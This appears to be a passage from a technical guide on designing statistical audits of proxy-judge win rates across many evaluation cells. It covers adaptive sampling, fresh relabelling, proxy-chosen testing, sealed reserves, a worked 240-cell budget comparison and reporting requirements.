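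The result requires that benefits are not bunched near the cut-off at a distance where mistakes are both likely and large enough to matter. The invented example is close to this bad case. With a threshold of 55 per cent, every cell's true win rate is 5 points away, so rough estimates often put cells on the wrong side and each mistake loses 10 points. Casacuberta and Hardt suggest using the rough estimates to check for bunching, then collecting more data or changing K slightly to move the cut-off to where fewer benefits are bunched.

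*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of reallocating human judgements between systems, using results from 37 human evaluations of translation systems, averaging 15 systems and 570 items each. After people had judged every system on five items, the simplest method chose the next system with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the current leader was twice as likely to be chosen as the runner-up. Its correlation with the full human ranking, giving most weight to the top places, averaged 0.951, compared with 0.924 for an equal split and 0.951 for a method that could see all the results in advance.

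In 2025, WMT relied largely on automatic scores to choose systems for human evaluation, but it has since adopted dynamic sampling. WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system, except possibly obvious outliers, and to sample the weaker ones less and less as results came in. A system that the metrics underrate can then stay in contention if early human judgements favour it.

The 1/rank rule is unsuitable for auditing spurious gains because it concentrates on the best systems. Another of Zouhar and colleagues' methods, which scored 0.950, is closer to what an auditor needs. It chooses the system for which one more judgement would most increase certainty about the ranking. An auditor could instead choose the cell for which one more audit would most increase certainty about where cells fall relative to the threshold.

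Reallocation can also make cells harder to compare. If the hardest prompts come first, cells that leave the audit early have faced only hard prompts. Shuffling the prompts prevents this. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that annotators who see better and better outputs may change their standards. In an audit, experts who know that a second round contains only suspicious cells may become stricter, so the team should mix in some random cells without identifying them.

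### Fresh labels for suspicious cells

A cell can look bad in the first round because its gain is spurious or simply by chance. Suppose the team makes 20 comparisons in each of 60 random cells, of which 54 are sound and 6 are spurious, and sends every cell with 10 or fewer wins to a second round. On average, this selects 13 or 14 of the sound cells and 3 or 4 of the spurious ones. The selected sound cells have an average first-round win rate of about 46 per cent, although their true rate is 60 per cent.

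With 100 fresh comparisons, those sound cells will average 60 per cent again. If the team adds the first-round labels, the average falls to 57.6 per cent, and a one-sided test against 60 per cent at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm in about 12 per cent of the selected sound cells. The second-round verdict should therefore use only the fresh labels. The multiple testing correction then needs to cover only the 17 or so selected cells.

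The betting test is an exception, because its limit on false alarms holds whatever rule the team uses to decide which cells to continue. A cell can carry its winnings into the second round, but the correction must then count all 60 original cells. Clinical trials use combination tests, which merge evidence from separate stages, for a similar purpose. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* shows that the two approaches are formally equivalent. But the pooled win rate is biased under either method, so an estimate of the gain should still come from fresh labels.

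### Letting the proxy choose which cells to test

The team can also use proxy scores to choose which cells get an expert test. If those scores come from outputs the experts will not judge, the team can treat the audited cells as an ordinary set of tests. Using the same outputs for both can bias the tests, because the proxy and the experts then share sampling errors.

Xu and colleagues' method remains valid in that situation. Each cell starts with a proxy p-value Q, a guess at what the expert test would show. The team chooses a number γ below 1 and runs the expert test with probability 1 − γQ. If the test gives a p-value P, the team reports P/(1 − γ). If it skips the test, it reports Q. With γ = 0.5, a cell with Q = 0.02 is tested 99 per cent of the time, and a cell with Q = 0.8 is tested 60 per cent of the time.

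If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of reporting a value below any level s is at most s. The case where the cell is not tested adds at most γs to this chance, because small values of Q almost always lead to a test. The case where it is tested adds at most (1 − γ)s, because the team has increased the cell's p-value. The bound holds even if Q is inaccurate.

The proxies' accuracy does affect power, though. Xu and colleagues simulated 5,000 hypotheses, a fifth of them false. With informative proxies, the method detected 59.9 per cent of the false ones, while the same number of tests chosen at random detected 52.7 per cent. When the proxies pointed the wrong way, the method detected only 5.3 per cent, compared with 37.1 per cent for random testing. An auditor who lets a compromised judge choose the cells could therefore control false alarms and still miss nearly every spurious gain.

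The method is also a poor fit for a very small budget. If the proxy p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it tests more than half the cells whatever the value of γ. *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2025) adapts it to run an exact number of expensive tests and still report a valid p-value for every hypothesis. But if a cell has a low chance of being tested and goes untested, its p-value will be near 1, which gives almost no information about its gain.

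With Xu and colleagues' p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee on the false discovery rate. A nominal 5 per cent rate is certain only to stay below about 20 per cent, even when the expert tests are independent. A version for e-values keeps the full guarantee however the tests depend on one another. It flags the k cells with the highest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all of them are at least m/(αk). With m = 240 cells and a rate of α = 10 per cent, it can flag 24 cells only if each cell's bettor has reached at least £100.

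### Reusing audit results

Once developers act on an audit's findings, the audited prompts and cells no longer provide independent evidence. If a team trains the model on the experts' verdicts, the model may improve only on the audited prompts. If the team recalibrates the judge on those verdicts with isotonic regression, the mean residual on them becomes exactly zero, so the judge passes the residual test automatically.

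Choosing a configuration by its audit results causes a similar problem. If six equally good configurations each get 263 comparisons, the best result will overstate its configuration's gain by about 4 points on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies this effect, the *winner's curse*, in model leaderboards. A statistical correction reduced the inflation, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank. For a single chosen configuration, a fresh set of comparisons is simpler than a correction and gives an unbiased estimate.

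To allow a fresh comparison later, the team sets aside a *sealed reserve* of randomly chosen prompts before the first round. Someone outside the training effort holds them and releases them only for the final check. Experts spend no time on the reserve until then, because they judge only the final model's outputs. If the developers change the model in response to the result, those prompts become ordinary development data, and testing the next claim requires new prompts.

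What the team holds in reserve should depend on the claim it wants to test. It can use unseen prompts from an audited cell to test whether a repair works beyond the examples that revealed the fault, but it must reserve whole cells to test whether the repair works in other languages. If an audit finds invented citations in Telugu summaries and the developers retrain the model, checking new Telugu leaflets and a language that the first audit left out provides much stronger evidence than rechecking the original leaflets.

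When new prompts are too scarce to replace after each check, the team can use the same reserve a few times if each check reveals only a pass or a fail. With three checks, the second could test either of two models, depending on the first result, and the third any of four. This makes seven possible tests, so a Bonferroni level of 0.05/7, or about 0.7 per cent, covers them all. Ten checks would require a level of about 0.005 per cent. The calculation assumes that nobody sees the scores or the experts' comments, since either could reveal far more than a pass or a fail.

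## A worked plan for 240 cells

In the invented example, the proxy reports a win rate of 60 per cent for all 240 cells. This is the true rate for the 216 sound cells, but the true rate for the 24 bad ones is 50 per cent. How the team divides its 4,000 comparisons determines how many bad cells it finds and how many sound ones it wrongly flags.

In every plan below, the team flags a cell if the experts' win count is significantly below the proxy's 60 per cent win rate, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Earlier examples mostly used two-sided tests, which allow only 2.5 per cent on the low side and so flag fewer cells of both kinds. All the counts are averages over many repetitions, calculated as if the experts make no mistakes.

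### Four ways to spend the budget

- The *deep* plan draws 15 cells at random and collects 263 comparisons in each. It flags cells with 144 wins or fewer.
- The *shallow* plan collects 16 comparisons in all 240 cells and flags those with 6 wins or fewer.
- The *two-stage* plan collects 10 comparisons in every cell and retests those with 4 wins or fewer. This selects 24 × 0.377 = 9.0 bad cells and 216 × 0.166 = 35.9 sound ones. The remaining 1,600 comparisons provide about 35 fresh ones for each, and the plan flags cells with 16 wins or fewer out of 35.
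- The *risk* plan takes the 48 cells with the highest risk scores and 12 random cells from the other 192, with 66 comparisons in each. It flags cells with 33 wins or fewer.

If the top 48 contain half the bad cells, the 12 random cells add 12 × 12/192 = 0.75 bad cells on average, for a total of 12.75. If the score is useless, the 60 audited cells contain 6 bad ones on average, the same as a random sample.

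| Plan | Comparisons | True flags (bad cells tested × chance of a flag) | False flags (sound cells tested × chance of a flag) | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 3,945 | 1.5 × 0.945 = 1.4 | 13.5 × 0.047 = 0.6 | 69% |
| Shallow | 3,840 | 24 × 0.2273 = 5.5 | 216 × 0.0583 = 12.6 | 30% |
| Two-stage | 3,975 | 9.0 × 0.368 = 3.3 | 35.9 × 0.0615 = 2.2 | 60% |
| Risk, useful score | 3,960 | 12.75 × 0.549 = 7.0 | 47.25 × 0.0637 = 3.0 | 70% |
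| Risk, useless score | 3,960 | 6 × 0.549 = 3.3 | 54 × 0.0637 = 3.4 | 49% |

*Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* supports the figure for the deep plan with a table of sample sizes for exact tests in medical pilot studies. Distinguishing a rate of 50 per cent from one of 40 per cent with 95 per cent power takes 268 observations, and this is the same problem seen from the baseline's side.

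Three of the tests slightly exceed the 5 per cent level because a win count must be a whole number. *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* describes the same difficulty and notes that a strict exact test can fall well below its nominal level. Lowering each cut-off by one win would keep the tests under 5 per cent. The shallow plan would then give 2.5 true and 4.1 false flags, the two-stage plan 2.3 and 1.1, and the risk plan with a useful score 5.8 and 1.8.

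### Why no plan wins on every count

The risk plan finds the most bad cells, but only if the score works. The deep plan raises the fewest false alarms and measures each audited cell most precisely, to within about 6 points either way, compared with 12 for the risk plan and 25 for the shallow plan. However, it finds no bad cells in about 22 per cent of samples.

The shallow plan gives poor verdicts on individual cells, but it covers every cell. It estimates the average win rate over all cells with a standard error of 0.8 points. It also collects 480 comparisons in each language, so if every gain in Telugu were spurious, the Telugu average would be more than four standard errors below 60 per cent. A team has good reason to choose this plan if it suspects that gains are spurious across whole languages rather than in scattered cells.

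The result of the two-stage plan depends on how it splits the budget between the stages. Feng, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control*, studied the same choice in drug discovery, where laboratories test many compounds cheaply and retest the promising ones with a more accurate method. They control false positives only in the second stage, because the first only shortens the list. Their program simulates many ways to split the budget and picks the one with the most confirmed hits. In simulations where 10 to 20 per cent of compounds were useful, the chosen design found more of them than two standard designs with the same budget.

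Trying other splits helps here too. Suppose the team screens with 5 comparisons per cell and retests only cells with 0 or 1 wins. That selects 4.5 bad and 18.8 sound cells, and leaves about 120 fresh comparisons for each. Flagging cells with 63 wins or fewer gives 3.3 true flags, as before, but only 1.1 false ones. Feng and colleagues assumed a second test three times as precise as the first, so retesting looked better in their analysis than it would if the same experts judged both rounds.

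The number of cells that reach the second stage also varies by chance. With the original screen, it will usually be between 33 and 57, so the team should fix a rule for dividing the remaining comparisons before it sees the screening results.

### What each kind of error costs

*AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees US company auditors, distinguishes between the two errors. It says that wrongly rejecting a correct account mainly harms efficiency, because further checks would ordinarily reveal the mistake, while wrongly accepting a misstated account harms the audit's effectiveness. The same is true of proxy gains, unless a flag makes the team abandon a configuration for good.

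The table adds up the cost of missed cells and false flags, with one false flag costing one unit.

| Plan | A missed cell costs 1 | A missed cell costs 3 | A missed cell costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 24.0 | 72.0 | 240.0 |
| Deep | 23.2 | 68.4 | 226.5 |
| Shallow | 31.1 | 68.2 | 198.1 |
| Two-stage | 22.9 | 64.2 | 208.9 |
| Risk, useful score | 20.0 | 54.0 | 173.0 |
| Risk, useless score | 24.1 | 65.6 | 210.5 |

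With a useful score, the risk plan has the lowest loss in every column. Without one, the two-stage plan has the lowest loss until a missed cell is weighted about five times as heavily as a false alarm, and beyond that the shallow plan does. When the two errors are weighted equally, the shallow plan is worse than no audit.

These totals treat all missed cells as equally harmful. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually if they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk for it. If one of the 240 cells is a medical assistant about to be released, the team should give it 263 comparisons regardless of its risk score and divide the remaining 3,737 among the others.

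The cut-off should also depend on the costs. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, argue that a fixed 5 per cent level is arbitrary, and that researchers should choose the level that minimises the combined cost of both errors at the smallest effect that matters. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, gives the expected cost per test as

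C₀(1 − P)α + C₁Pβ

In an audit, P is the share of tested cells that are bad, α is the chance of flagging a sound cell and β is the chance of missing a bad one. C₀ is the loss from a false flag and C₁ is the loss from a miss.

With a useful score, a quarter of the 48 high-risk cells are bad. Suppose a miss is five times as harmful as a false flag. At the cut-off of 33 wins, the expected loss per cell is 0.75 × 0.064 + 5 × 0.25 × 0.451 = 0.61. At 37 wins, α rises to 0.297 and β falls to 0.134, so the expected loss falls to 0.39. The team would find about 10 of the 12 bad cells instead of 7, but would also flag about 11 sound ones instead of 2.

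If the score is useless and only a tenth of those cells are bad, the looser cut-off raises the average loss from 0.28 to 0.33. Aisbett found that the best significance level is very sensitive to such guesses. Aisbett suggests testing at several levels and making a different decision at each, which may lead to a lower average loss than using a single level chosen under wrong assumptions. For example, the team could hold back any cell with 33 wins or fewer and collect more comparisons in cells with 34 to 37.

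### How good the risk score has to be

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a US workplace safety programme that assigned some inspections at random. An inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. The paper estimates that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine learning model predicted the largest benefit.

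In the example, the difference between a useless score and a useful one is about as large:

| Bad cells among the 48 riskiest | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 4.8 (useless score) | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 17 | 9.6 | 2.7 |

The score does not have to be excellent for the risk plan to work well. With 9 bad cells in the top 48, the risk plan finds as many as the shallow plan, with a quarter as many false flags. If a miss is three times as bad as a false flag, 7 are enough to beat the two-stage plan, even with the smaller screen. But if the score tends to rank bad cells low, as one based on a compromised judge might, the risk plan does worse than random selection.

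The audit results are only weak evidence of whether the score is useful. The team should expect to flag about 19 per cent of the high-risk cells and 9 per cent of the random ones if the score is useful, and about 11 per cent of each if it is useless. Twelve random cells would yield only one or two flags in either case, so a team with no record of past audits has little basis for trusting its score and should prefer the two-stage plan.

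### If bad cells still win 55 per cent

So far, a bad cell has had no gain at all. If the true win rate there is 55 per cent, half the proxy gain is real and the experts' results are harder to tell from 60 per cent. The false flags stay the same, but every plan finds fewer bad cells:

| Plan | True flags at 50% | True flags at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Shallow | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Two-stage | 3.3 | 1.1 |
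| Risk, useful score | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Risk, useless score | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The two-stage plan loses two-thirds of its true flags because a bad cell has to score badly in both stages to be flagged. The shallow plan now finds almost as many bad cells as the risk plan, but four out of five of its flags are false. Restoring the deep plan's 95 per cent power would take about 1,055 comparisons per cell, so the budget would cover only three cells.

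The team may not need to find such cells. If it counts a gain as spurious only when the true gain is below 3 points, a cell at 55 per cent has a real gain, but the proxy shows it as twice as large. The overstatement matters if the team plans to publish the size of the gain, but less if it only wants to avoid releasing a model that is no better than the baseline.

Expert errors add false flags. With an error rate of 10 per cent, a true 60 per cent looks like 58. The deep plan would then wrongly flag 2.1 sound cells instead of 0.6, and the risk plan 5.5 instead of 3.0. A team that has estimated this error rate from double-rated prompts should test against 58 per cent instead of 60.

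### From flags to a decision

Suppose that in the team's past audits, the riskiest fifth of cells contained about half the failures, and that the team considers a miss three times as bad as a false flag. It therefore chooses the risk plan. Based on the experts' verdicts, it flags 9 of the 48 high-risk cells and 1 of the 12 randomly chosen ones.

A flag means that the proxy probably overstated the gain, but it does not prove that the true gain is below 3 points. If past experience holds, about 74 per cent of flags on high-risk cells are correct, compared with about 37 per cent on randomly chosen cells. The team keeps the baseline model in all ten cells and gives them priority for fresh comparisons when it has more money.

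The absence of a flag is weak evidence too. A high-risk cell that passes still has about a 14 per cent chance of being bad, down from 25 per cent but higher than the 6 per cent for an unchecked low-risk cell. If the team needs firm evidence about a cell before a release, it has to collect more comparisons there, whether or not the cell passed.

To estimate the total number of bad cells, the team weights the flag in the random group by 192/12 = 16, the inverse of its sampling probability. The weighted total is 9 + 16 = 25 flags. If all 240 cells were sound, the expected number of flags would be 240 × 0.0637 = 15.3. Each bad cell adds 0.549 − 0.0637 = 0.485 to that number, so the estimate is (25 − 15.3)/0.485 = 20 bad cells. The standard error is about 32, so the team learns almost nothing about the total from this audit.

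### What the written record must state

Readers can judge an audit only if the team reports how it was done, and published evaluations often leave this out. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) took 284 papers on generated text from language technology conferences and checked them against 20 reporting criteria. Only about half of the papers included the guidelines given to evaluators, and very few reported a power analysis or statistical confidence. Papers got credit for a criterion even if the information they gave was incomplete.

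For the invented audit, the record would contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A true gain below 3 points is spurious. The team flags a cell with 33 wins or fewer out of 66. It fixed both numbers before the first judgement. |
| Selection rule | The 48 highest risk scores, with the formula attached, and 12 random cells from the other 192. |
| Inclusion probabilities | 1 for each high-risk cell and 1/16 for each of the others. |
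| Judgements per cell | 66, with one expert per prompt, plus the number of ties and double-rated prompts. |
| Detectable gap | 17 points with 90 per cent power. The power to detect a 10-point gap is 55 per cent. |
| Stopping rule | 66 judgements in every cell, with no test before the last one. |
| Cells flagged | 10 of 60, with the win rates and intervals of all 60. |
| Unchecked cells | No verdict on any of the 180. The estimated total of 20 bad cells has a standard error of 32. |

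Existing reporting templates include several of these items. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the performance threshold and whether they registered it in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks how evaluators chose the sample size and the smallest detectable effect, and how they handled multiple comparisons and optional stopping. Lee also recommends reporting the detectable margin next to the win rate. In this audit, a reader who saw only "50 cells passed" would not know that the test misses nearly half of 10-point gaps.

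Readers need the inclusion probabilities to correct for the excess of risky cells in the sample. They also need a selection rule detailed enough for someone else to repeat. The news site FedScoop reported that GAO found the IRS had not finished documenting the models that choose tax returns for its research audits. GAO warned that the IRS might therefore struggle to apply the models consistently and retain knowledge of how they work.

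The record should list every audited cell, including those with inconclusive results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names selective reporting as a threat to such trials and warns that comparisons between subgroups need much larger samples than overall comparisons. A team that audited seven or eight cells per language should therefore not claim that the proxy works better in one language than in another.

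Sometimes a team can't audit a cell it selected, for instance because no qualified Bhojpuri speaker is available. The team can then apply PCAOB's rule for missing documents, which is to treat the item as misstated and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the auditor has to find other evidence. The team should not quietly replace the cell with an easier one, because that would make the inclusion probabilities wrong.

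Even if none of the 12 random cells had been flagged, roughly 75 of the 192 low-risk cells could still have been bad, allowing for the bad cells that a test on 66 comparisons misses. The record should therefore list the 180 unchecked cells as unaudited and their proxy gains as unconfirmed.
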